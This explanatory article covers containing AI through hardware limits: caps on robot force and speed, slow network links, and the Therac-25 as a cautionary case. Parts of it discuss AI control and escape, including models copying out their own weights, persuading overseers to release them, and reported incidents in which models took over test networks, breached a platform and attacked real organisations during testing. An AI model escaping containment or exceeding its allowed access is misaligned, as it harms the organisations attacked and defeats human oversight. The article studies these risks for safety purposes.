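# Hardware limits on robot force, robot speed and network bandwidth as a way to contain AI

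## What does it mean to contain an AI with physical limits?

Containing an AI with physical limits means building the equipment it acts through so that the equipment cannot cause a particular harm. The AI may control a robot, or it may run on servers and act only through a network. In both cases, the main attraction is that the limit does not depend on the AI behaving well. Engineers can measure a motor or a cable on a test bench, but nobody has a reliable way to determine what a large learned model will do in every situation it might encounter.

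Consider a household robot with motors too weak, and arms too light and slow, to injure anyone with a blow, even at full power. A software fault, a hostile operator or a bad decision by the AI may still make it hit somebody, but the blow will not injure them.

The other standard case concerns data. A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the model on large quantities of text, images or other data and repeatedly making small adjustments that improve the output. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without its developer's permission. This makes exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of the weights out of a protected place, a serious concern, whether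 a thief or the model itself does it. A slow enough link makes the copying impractical. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a 56-kilobit-per-second telephone modem from the 1990s would take about four and a half years to send.

### Three conditions

Both cases rest on the same argument. Let X be some amount of the quantity that matters, such as force, speed or transmitted data. Then:

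1. The harm needs more than X.
2. The hardware cannot deliver more than X.
3. No other route to the harm exists.

If all three statements are true, the harm cannot happen, whatever the software does. The difficulty is finding out whether they are true of a given robot or data center.

The threshold in condition 1 depends on the part of the body or the file being protected, so it is rarely a single number. An eye tolerates much less force than a palm, and compressing a model's weights may reduce the amount of data a thief has to move. A limit on force works at every moment because a blow injures at once, but a thief can move a file out in small pieces over months. A cap on data per second therefore protects the weights only for a stated length of time, unless something also caps the total.

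Condition 1 also covers only one named harm at a time. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that roboticists have traditionally equated safety with staying out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions or excessive forces on a human partner. The paper lists hazards that this idea misses, including a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia after its owner tells it to clean the kitchen. Pouring takes hardly any force, so condition 1 is false for that harm and a weaker motor would not prevent it.

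Condition 2 is about the equipment and is the easiest of the three to test, but the rated values on a label are not enough. Many electric motors can briefly produce far more torque than they can sustain, so their true maximum may be well above the rated value. Harmful energy can also come from sources other than the motors. For example, even a weak arm can drop a heavy pan on someone's foot.

Condition 3 is the hardest to establish because it is a negative claim about everything outside the limit. A weak robot can pick up a knife, which can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a bare hand. A slow network link does not stop an employee from carrying data out on a disk, or data from leaving through a side channel, meaning a path other than the links that are supposed to carry it. A more capable AI may well find more ways around a limit like these, even though better software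 does not make a motor stronger.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach "boxing". He classed it with methods that limit what an AI can do, rather than those that shape its goals, and divided it into two kinds. Physical containment keeps the system from affecting the outside world except through a few chosen channels. Informational containment restricts what may pass through those channels. A slow link is mostly informational containment, though it limits only the amount of information and not the content. A weak robot fits less neatly, because it has arms in the same room as people and its designers assume they can limit what the arms do, whereas Bostrom's boxed system has no arms outside the box. Bostrom also worried that a sufficiently persuasive system might talk the people who read its output into letting it out. This would be a failure of condition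 3, which limits on motors and cables don't prevent.

### What enforces a limit

A robot's maximum speed may be set by its gears or by a number in a settings file. The two robots look identical until a person or program tries to raise the limit. The table lists limits from the hardest to raise to the easiest.

| What sets the limit | On a robot | On a data link | What it takes to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
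| Physical construction | Small motors, light arms | A transmitter with no faster mode | New parts, and a person to fit them |
| Fixed circuitry | A current limiter wired into the motor supply | A chip with a permanently wired data rate | A person who rewires or replaces the board |
| A safety controller with its own firmware | A separate, simple computer that cuts motor power above a set speed | A separate device that counts outgoing bytes and closes the link | New firmware or a new setting on that device |
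| A setting in the main software | A top-speed value in the control program | A rate limit in the server's operating system | Permission to change the program, or a bug that gives it |
| The model's training | A learned tendency to move gently | A learned refusal to copy itself | Possibly just an unusual situation |

Only the top two rows are hardware-enforced limits in the strict sense, meaning caps that the AI's software cannot raise. A safety controller comes close if nothing the AI can reach can rewrite its firmware, the program stored on the device. If the main computer can send it updates over a cable, the limit is effectively another software setting that takes more steps to change. The controller also has to detect a violation before it can react, so some harm may occur first, whereas a motor too weak to exceed the limit involves no such delay.

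Some hardware does not fit neatly into a single row. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes putting the rules by which several AI agents coordinate, including timing windows and the need for human approval, into field-programmable gate arrays. These are chips whose internal logic an engineer can load and later replace, and the proposal uses them because their timing is predictable. But a limit in a replaceable circuit is only as firm as the control over who may replace it, and the paper lists reconfiguration during a mission, without loss of the hardware guarantees, as an open problem. Below these chips, the design has a layer of analogue or embedded devices, close to the motors, that clamp the actuators and limit thrust regardless of what the layers above command. The paper describes a concept,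 with no prototype or measurements, so it is evidence only of how some engineers would order the layers.

Training comes last because much safety training for language models teaches them to avoid harmful text, and an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. A text filter also doesn't check whether a movement stays within the limits of the machine or the room. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies. The survey treats sensors, actuators and power supply as the last line of defence against physical harm, but recommends combining hardware constraints with trained-in good behaviour. This seems right, since a robot could mix bleach and ammonia while moving slowly and gently.

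### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a medical machine of the 1980s, shows what can happen when designers move a limit down this table. It was a linear accelerator that fired a beam of electrons, or X-rays made from them, to destroy tumours. Its maker, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-20 with a French partner by adding a computer to an accelerator that could already run without one. The Therac-20 kept the older machine's independent protective circuits and its mechanical interlocks, which block an action until some condition holds.

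The Therac-25 was designed for computer control from the outset. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), AECL decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safeguards and used software for much of their work. The machine still had a system that cut power after a hardware malfunction, contrary to popular accounts that AECL removed every interlock, but it had no independent circuits to check the beam when the software was at fault. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

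Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, in six known accidents, they gave patients massive overdoses. At least three of the patients, including one who already had terminal cancer, died from the overdose or its complications.

In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, saw the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but one part of the program had already read the entry and missed the change, so the machine fired with mismatched settings. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested the dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The console displayed an underdose because the intense beam had saturated the sensors. An automatic shutoff was triggered only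 after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Three weeks later, the same error gave a second patient in Tyler a fatal dose.

The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from an unrelated mistake. A counter in the program could not go above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. When the counter was at zero, the program skipped its check on the position of a component in the beam's path, and an operator happened to press a button at that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

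The Therac-20's software also had the Tyler error, but nobody knew for years. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. After news of the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students' odd ways of editing entries were triggering the same bug. Each time, the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on. The same error killed two people on the Therac-25. The comparison is unusually close to a controlled experiment, although the two machines differed in other respects.

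The repairs made the limit stronger again. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and the final correction plan included a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse. The Therac could never have the strongest sort of limit, which is to be too weak to injure, because an accelerator that destroys tumours has to be able to burn tissue. Its safety depended on a circuit detecting a wrong configuration and cutting the beam in time. A robot that folds laundry does not need dangerous force, so the strongest sort of limit is at least possible for it.

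Hardware safeguards can also fail, for example when they guard against the wrong cause. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch, modified the switches and told customers that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Its engineers had never managed to reproduce the supposed fault, and the overdoses continued. Leveson and Turner object to blaming the accidents on software alone, and also name poor follow-up of reported incidents and unrealistic risk estimates as factors. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective some thirty years after the accidents, adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which makes them settings again rather than physical limits.

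### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Unlike the Therac's software, which had no aims and did not search for gaps in the interlocks, some current AI systems can search for gaps, and do it well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026 its staff reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December those two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

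Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It also reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the released product to break into a real company's network. These caveats matter less for containment. Anyone assessing whether a barrier will hold against a model should assume that the model's trained-in restraint has failed, because the barrier is meant for that situation.

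In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three real organisations. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

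None of these episodes tested a hardware-enforced limit, so they aren't evidence that such limits work. They are a reason to put less trust in the barriers in the lower rows of the table, which are settings and programs that a capable enough system may be able to change. In both companies' incidents, the models got out over an internet connection. A test environment without one would have closed that route, but it would also have ruled out any test that needs the live internet.

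## How much force and speed can a robot have before it can injure someone?

For a robot, condition 1 requires a threshold of force or speed below which contact does no harm. That threshold depends on what counts as harm, since bruising someone takes more force than causing pain, and breaking a bone takes more still. Whether a person can push the robot away or outrun it depends on separate thresholds, because a robot too gentle to bruise anyone could still hold them down.

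Standards for industrial robots mostly use the pain threshold, partly because researchers can measure it. Volunteers can report when pressure starts to hurt, but researchers can't ethically injure them to find out how much force causes damage. Injury data comes mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) points out that these are poor guides to the first mild damage in living tissue. Pain normally starts before damage does, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. This is an assumption, though a fairly safe one for blunt contact with a healthy adult.

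### Pain limits for each part of the body

The usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025, ISO moved the specification's contact limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2, the broader standard for installing industrial robots. The limits apply to power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person but must stay below stated force and pressure values. Since the 2025 revision, only a complete application, including its tools, can qualify as safe for shared work, rather than a robot by itself.

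Much of the data comes from the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. The German accident insurers (DGUV) commissioned the work and describe it on their page *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. They had earlier searched the literature for the point at which injury begins, which they took to be swelling or a minor bruise.

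Slow pressing does not reproduce a collision well, and tissue tolerates more force in a brief knock than under steady pressure. The specification therefore doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second on most of the body, but not on the face, skull or forehead. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) applied the rule to robot arms with and without padding, allowing up to 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, after that. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, reports later studies, from 2015 to 2019, in which a pendulum struck more than 100 people and a pressing device pinched them. The institute used the results to calculate separate limits for impact and pinching on all 29 body parts.

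The specification limits both force and pressure because a narrow surface concentrates the load. The force limits apply to blunt parts of a robot and the pressure limits to semi-sharp ones (DGUV, 2019). Where pressure is the tighter limit, spreading the contact over two square centimetres instead of one doubles the permitted force. The specification does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, and its limits do not cover a knife in the gripper.

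All of these numbers are for healthy adults. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue that acceptable limits depend on the user, and that a robot working near a premature infant's head would need evidence specific to that case. Household robots will be around toddlers and frail older people, whom a factory can keep away from its robots.

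### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of a collision depends on the body as well as the robot, so engineers usually turn the force limit into a speed limit. The specification models the robot as a moving mass, the body part as a second mass at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring.

This model uses the robot's effective mass, which is the mass a person feels when the moving part hits them. The specification's estimate is the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load counts as 15 kilograms.

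When the two masses meet, the robot slows down, the body part speeds up and the spring compresses. The force peaks when both are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that common speed, and from it the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring by then:

energy = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

Here v is the robot's speed before contact. The quantity μ, the reduced mass, is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

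v = F / √(kμ)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's constants. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 for brief contact. The stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre), and the effective mass is 40 kilograms. With a 15-kilogram robot, the reduced mass μ is 10.9 kilograms, and the formula gives a speed limit of 280 / √(25,000 × 10.9), or about 0.54 metres per second for brief contact. This is less than half a normal walking pace. At that speed, the robot has 2.2 joules of kinetic energy, about 1.6 of which go into compressing the chest by 11 millimetres. The rest remains kinetic energy as the robot and chest move together.

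The hand has the same force limit but is three times as stiff, which by itself would lower the permitted speed. The permitted speed still rises to about 1.35 metres per second, because the hand's effective mass is only 0.6 kilograms, which reduces μ to 0.58 kilograms. A free hand is light enough for the robot to push aside before much force builds up.

The table gives the specification's force limits for sustained contact, along with its stiffnesses and effective masses, as Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list them. The last two columns show the formula's results for a 15-kilogram robot, and the final column is for a body part that cannot move.

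| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed, body free (m/s) | Top speed, body trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

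The effective mass for a thigh is 75 kilograms, the mass of a whole person, because someone standing on a leg cannot easily pull it back from a blow.

Real robots do not follow this simple model closely. An arm's effective mass changes with its posture and the direction of the blow, but the specification's estimate ignores both. Hoffmann's university lecture *Humanoid robots* (2024) shows measurements of robot arms striking downwards with the same speed, mass and stiffness. The specification predicted the same force for each, yet the measured forces differed by 100 percent. Zanella and colleagues find that the estimate is usually too cautious, but that in some postures the real effective mass is higher than estimated and the calculated speed is unsafe. A guarantee based on the formula would have to assume the worst posture the arm can reach.

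### When the body cannot move away

A hand resting on a workbench can't move away from a robot pressing down on it. The formula treats the hand as having infinite mass, so μ becomes the full mass of the robot. The contact is also sustained, so the force limit is not doubled. For the 15-kilogram robot, the permitted speed at the hand drops from 1.35 to 0.13 metres per second. The permitted speed at the chest drops much less, because even an unpinned chest is too heavy to be knocked aside easily.

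Zanella and colleagues argue that the specification gets this case wrong because it uses the lower force limit for sustained contact but keeps the person's ordinary effective mass, as if the hand could still recoil. For the same robot and hand, that method allows 0.67 metres per second, about five times the speed that the trapped-body formula gives. At 0.67 metres per second, the model predicts a peak force of roughly 700 newtons on a trapped hand, against a limit of 140. The discrepancy is largest for the neck, arms and hands. It matters because trapping is a common way for robots to hurt people. Trapping accounted for most of the injuries in accident data that the United Auto Workers union published in 2004.

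A robot with good sensors could move more slowly near a face than near a shoulder. A speed cap built into the gears applies everywhere, so it has to be low enough for the most sensitive body part the robot can reach. Zanella and colleagues calculate such limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms without a tool. Its limit is 0.15 metres per second if it might hit a face, or 0.10 if it might trap the head.

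### Crash tests with robots

These speeds are very low, and some roboticists consider such limits far too strict. The best-known evidence comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), where researchers put robots through car-style crash tests. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) collects the results.

In the first tests, at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, DLR's own lightweight arm struck a standard frontal-crash dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The arm weighs 14 kilograms and has a reach of 1.1 metres, and its effective mass in the head tests was about 4 kilograms. The team recorded the usual injury measures for the head, neck and chest, including the Head Injury Criterion, a score that carmakers calculate from the acceleration of the head during a blow. Every measure fell in the lowest quarter of the range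 that the European car-safety programme marks green, its best rating.

The arm then hit a human volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second on the head. The researchers had programmed it to continue along its path after a collision, but the volunteer was not injured. If the arm's effective mass was again about 4 kilograms, the specification's formula would have allowed only about 0.9 metres per second at the chest. This is some evidence that pain limits leave a wide margin before injury, though it comes from one person and one robot with well-rounded surfaces.

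To test the effect of greater weight, the team struck a simplified dummy head with three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. The two heavier robots produced nearly the same head-injury scores at the same speed. Even the largest robot produced a score of only 135 at 2.9 metres per second, which corresponds to a 1.2 percent chance of serious injury, and 246 at 3.7 metres per second, which corresponds to a 3.6 percent chance.

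This follows from the formula for μ. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, μ is practically the mass of the head, so making the robot heavier barely increases the force. The team calculated that an effective mass of 17 kilograms already produces 90 percent of the greatest possible force. Being hit by an enormous robot at 2 metres per second is about the same as running into a wall at that speed, which hurts but is unlikely to kill.

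A blow with a low head-injury score can still cause injury. The score comes from car-crash testing and mainly separates life-threatening blows from the rest. The forces in the tests reached thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face. Haddadin and colleagues used cautious values for bone stiffness and calculated that a heavy robot could fracture most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. The forehead is tougher and can withstand impacts at about 2 metres per second.

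In the same tests, the peak of a blow to the head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. Having the robot react to the collision, even with an ideally fast detector, did not change the injury scores because its motors could not take the energy out of the arm in time. For a hard, fast blow, the limit therefore has to act before contact. A controller that keeps the robot slow can help, and so can soft padding.

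Trapping removes the protection that comes from the head's small mass. The head cannot move off with the robot, so the tissue and the brakes have to absorb all of the robot's energy, and a heavier robot has more of it. The team simulated this at 2 metres per second, with each robot braking as hard as it could:

| Robot's weight (kg) | Effective mass (kg) | Force on a trapped upper jaw (kN) | Force on a trapped forehead (kN) |
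|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | about 4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 54 | 12 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 235 | 67 | 5.1 | 16.3 |
| 2,350 | 1,870 | 23.6 | 86.3 |

Every robot broke the upper jaw, which fractures at about 0.66 kilonewtons, and all but the lightest also broke the forehead. The forces grew roughly with the square root of the effective mass, as the trapped-body formula predicts. At 1 metre per second, however, the lightweight arm produced 0.6 kilonewtons and broke nothing.

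Even a slow robot arm can injure someone when its elbow is nearly straight. As the elbow straightens, a modest torque at the joint produces a very large force along the arm, much as a car jack lifts a car with a small effort at the handle. Near full stretch, the lightweight arm could break the jaw of someone whose head it had pinned against a wall, even while moving slowly. In the worst case, the danger began 27 centimetres before the arm was straight. The force builds up slowly enough in this posture for collision detection to work, and in simulation, detection kept the force below the level that would break the jaw. A mechanical stop that keeps the elbow bent would also limit the force, without depending on software. The researchers say that keeping the arm out of this posture would hardly restrict its normal uses.

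Haddadin and colleagues used these results to criticise the 2006 edition of the industrial standard, which let a robot work beside people if it met any one of three conditions: a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second, a power of at most 80 watts or a static force of at most 150 newtons. They said these limits were more than ten times too strict and had no basis in biomechanical analysis. The crash tests support them for cases when a blunt surface hits someone who is free to move. But by the pain-based formula, a 15-kilogram robot moving at 0.25 metres per second is already too fast for contact with a face or a trapped hand. Much of the disagreement is about whether the limit should prevent pain or serious injury, and whether the person can move away. For containment, the limit has to be based on the trapped case, because an AI that meant harm could deliberately pin someone.

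### Outrunning and overpowering a robot

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the company's humanoid robot, now called Optimus, in August 2021. Tesla had no prototype to show, and an actor in a body suit danced on stage instead (Fortune, 2021). Musk said that "at a mechanical level, at a physical level", people would be able to run away from the robot and "most likely overpower it", which describes a limit in the robot's construction rather than its software.

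The planned robot was 1.73 metres tall, weighed 57 kilograms and had a top speed of 8 kilometres per hour (5 miles per hour), according to InsideEVs. The Drive quotes Musk as adding that anyone who could run faster than that would be fine. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk’s building Tesla Bots now, but don’t panic*, the robot would carry 45 pounds (20 kilograms), deadlift 150 pounds (68 kilograms) and lift 10 pounds (4.5 kilograms) with its arms extended.

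Most healthy adults could easily outrun such a robot over a short distance, since eight kilometres per hour is a slow jog. Many elderly people and small children cannot run that fast, though, and a person may tire before the robot's battery runs down.

Whether a person could overpower the robot is harder to judge. In a shoving match, each side can push only as hard as the grip of its feet on the floor allows, however strong its muscles or motors are. If both have a friction coefficient of 0.6, a reasonable value for rubber on a dry floor, a 75-kilogram person can push with at most about 440 newtons before slipping, and a 57-kilogram robot with about 340. The person would have the advantage if strong enough to use it. Someone who weighs 45 kilograms could push with only about 265 newtons and would lose to a robot pushing with its full 340. Breaking free from the robot's hands might be harder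 still, since they must together hold nearly 670 newtons to deadlift 68 kilograms. "Most likely" therefore seems about right for an average adult who has not been grabbed, but too optimistic for a child.

A robot that people can outrun and overpower may still injure them. The specification's formula is meant for industrial arms, but it gives a rough idea of what happens if the 2021 design walks into someone. The specification counts half the robot's mass, which gives a limit of about 0.43 metres per second for a brief blow to the chest. The robot's planned top speed was five times that. It could also fall, and a 57-kilogram robot that topples from standing releases nearly 500 joules. In the tests on cadaver heads that Haddadin and colleagues cite, skull fractures usually began at around 50 joules.

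It is unclear whether Tesla's current robot keeps the promise. Images of Gen 3 appeared before any official unveiling, according to Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026). The available figures come from a third-party directory and are hard to reconcile. Humanoid.Guide's *OPTIMUS V2.5* gives the previous version a weight of 55 kilograms, a top speed of 14 kilometres per hour and a strength of 20 kilograms. Humanoid.Guide's *OPTIMUS GEN 3* lists 52 kilograms, 10 kilometres per hour and a strength of 50 kilograms. If these are even roughly right, both versions are faster than the 2021 ceiling, and many adults could not outrun a robot moving at 14 kilometres per hour. A strength figure in kilograms is also a poor guide to how hard the robot can push or grip. Buyers cannot yet check the figures, because Tesla now plans its first customer deliveries for late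 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

At least one competitor is advertising strength instead. In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a promotional video of a new humanoid, the H2-X, fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped person. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a robotics newsletter's account, notes that Unitree has published no specification sheet and that the video never shows whether a human operator was steering. The video is weak evidence of what the robot can do, but it suggests that Unitree expects strength to sell. A robot that could really do what the video shows would be far too strong for an ordinary person to overpower.

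## How is a robot built so that its software cannot exceed the limits?

Most robots move with electric motors, which have natural limits on torque, or turning force, and speed. Torque is proportional to the current in the motor's windings. Top speed depends on the supply voltage, because a spinning motor also acts as a generator and produces a voltage that opposes the supply. Once the two voltages are equal, no current flows and the motor stops accelerating.

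Motors tend to spin fast and push weakly, so most robot joints have a gearbox. According to Northwestern University's *Actuation, Gearing, and Friction*, an ideal gearbox with a ratio of N:1 divides the speed by N and multiplies the torque by N, which leaves the power unchanged. In a real gearbox, friction reduces the torque a little. The motor also adds resistance to acceleration at the joint, called reflected inertia, which the gearbox multiplies by N². This is because the motor has to spin N times as fast as the joint, and the gearbox multiplies the torque needed to speed the motor up by another factor of N.

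### One motor with two gearboxes

For example, a motor that produces 0.1 newton-metres of torque per ampere, with a fuse in its leads that limits the current to 10 amperes, can produce at most 1 newton-metre. On a 48-volt supply, it can spin at up to 480 radians per second, or about 4,600 revolutions per minute. In this example, the motor swings an arm 0.6 metres long, whose links have an effective mass of 2 kilograms at the hand. The motor's rotor, the part that spins, has an inertia of 0.0001 kg m².

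| | 10:1 gearbox | 100:1 gearbox |
|---|---|---|
| Torque at the joint | 10 N m | 100 N m |
| Force at the hand | 17 N | 167 N |
| Highest hand speed the voltage allows | 29 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| Mass the rotor adds at the hand | 0.03 kg | 2.8 kg |

With the 10:1 gearbox, the hand pushes with a force of 17 newtons, about the weight of a large bottle of water. This is below the pain limit in ISO/TS 15066 for every part of the body. But the speed ceiling of 29 metres per second is too high to protect people. Over a swing of 1 metre, the force does 17 joules of work, enough to bring 2 kilograms to about 4 metres per second. That is three times the speed that the specification's formula allows for a brief blow to the chest from an arm this light.

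The 100:1 gearbox limits the robot's hand to 2.9 metres per second, which is still too fast, and raises its force above the limit for sustained force on a person's face, skull, chest, abdomen and hands. The rotor also more than doubles the mass that a person feels in a collision.

Capping only force or only speed is therefore not enough, and changing the gearbox doesn't help, because both versions of the arm can deliver 480 watts. The designer has to reduce both the current and the voltage. With a limit of 1 ampere, an 8-volt supply and the 100:1 gearbox, the hand pushes with 17 newtons and moves at no more than about half a metre per second. At that speed, a blow to the chest would be safe, but a blow to the face would not. The arm has only 8 watts of power and would need springs or counterweights just to hold itself up.

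### Why the gear ratio matters in a collision

Eric Jang of 1X, a company that makes humanoid robots for the home, calculates the effect of N² in *Motor Physics* (2024). A 3-kilogram wheel turning at 5 radians per second has 3 joules of kinetic energy. If a lever on the wheel hits a fixed obstacle, the obstacle has to absorb all that energy. Jang then splits the wheel into two halves and has one drive the other through a 10:1 gearbox. The lever moves at the same speed, but the driving half spins ten times faster, which raises the energy to 150 joules. With a 100:1 gearbox, the energy is 15,000 joules.

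The trend is right, but the numbers are far too large for a real robot. Jang's spinning half is 80 centimetres across and has hundreds of times the inertia of a typical motor's rotor. A designer who chooses a higher gear ratio can also use a smaller motor, which cancels some of the increase.

Measurements on real arms show a smaller but still substantial difference. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *AthenaZero* a two-armed research robot with 5:1 gearboxes at the shoulders and most of its heavy parts close to the body. They swung a 1-kilogram pendulum into its wrist and into the wrist of a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm with gear ratios of 80:1 or more. AthenaZero had an effective mass of 0.83 kilograms and a peak force of 124 newtons, compared with 3.3 kilograms and 208 newtons for the Franka.

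Software can make a heavy arm feel lighter by measuring the force on it and moving with the push. According to work cited by Morgan and colleagues, this can reduce the motor's apparent inertia by a factor of about four to six. But the sensors can respond only after contact has begun, so the first instant of a blow depends on the arm's real mass. Morgan and colleagues also note that commercial "collaborative" robots are safe because of programmed safeguards rather than low inertia.

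AthenaZero is nevertheless a poor example of a contained robot. It threw a tennis ball at 30.8 metres per second, and its hand must have been moving at nearly that speed when it released the ball. Low gearing makes a collision at a given speed milder, but it also permits much higher speeds.

### Motors, fuses and current limiters

The simplest way to limit a robot's force is to fit a small motor, provided the designer calculates the limit from the motor's brief peak torque rather than its rated torque. If the windings in the example have a resistance of 0.2 ohms, the stalled motor could in principle draw 240 amperes from the 48-volt supply, 24 times what the fuse allows. The motor would soon burn out, but the robot needs only a fraction of a second to strike a blow. Torque rises less than current does, because the motor's iron saturates and more current then adds little.

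Fuses are slow as well. A fuse melts only after a current above its rating has heated it for long enough, which can take seconds at twice the rating. A fuse on the battery side also allows more than its rated current in the windings, because the electronics that drive a modern motor convert a high voltage and small current from the supply into a low voltage and large current in the windings. When the example motor is stalled, 10 amperes from the supply can become 49 amperes in the windings, which would let the 10:1 arm push with 82 newtons rather than 17.

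An electronic current limiter reacts much faster. Texas Instruments (2024) describes motor-driver chips whose overcurrent threshold depends on how the designer wires certain pins on the circuit board, so a program can't change it. These circuits mainly protect the transistors, so a designer who wants to protect people has to choose a much lower threshold. Chips that infer the current from the voltage across a transistor also become less accurate as the transistor warms up. In AthenaZero, off-the-shelf drivers limited the current to 70 amperes, although the motors could take 130. The robot's builders considered this a drawback because it weakened the throws.

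A low supply voltage limits speed in the same way, but the software for many brushless motors can raise this limit by timing the current so that it partly cancels the field of the motor's magnets. This technique, called field weakening, reduces the opposing voltage and lets the motor spin faster than the simple calculation predicts, so the calculation of the speed cap must account for it.

### Clutches, valves and governors

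A slip clutch is a joint held together by friction, springs or magnets that gives way above a set torque. Université Laval's *Force Limiting Devices* describes robot arms with a slip clutch at each motor. The arm stays stiff below the set torque, but above it the struck link disconnects from the rest of the robot, which also reduces the moving mass involved in the collision.

The clutch limits torque, however, so the force on a person depends on how far from the joint the arm touches them. A clutch set to 10 newton-metres limits the force at the end of a 0.6-metre arm to 17 newtons, but someone whose fingers are caught 10 centimetres from the joint can feel 100. In an arm with several joints, the permitted force also changes with posture. The Laval engineers avoid part of this problem in robots that hang from overhead, where linked parallelograms make the force threshold independent of the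 point of contact. For ordinary arms, they suggest clutches with electronically adjustable thresholds, which make the force more even but let software control part of the limit again. Clutches do not cap speed, because an arm can gradually reach a dangerous speed without reaching the torque at which the clutch slips. Wear can lower the threshold, and corrosion or a wrong adjustment can raise it.

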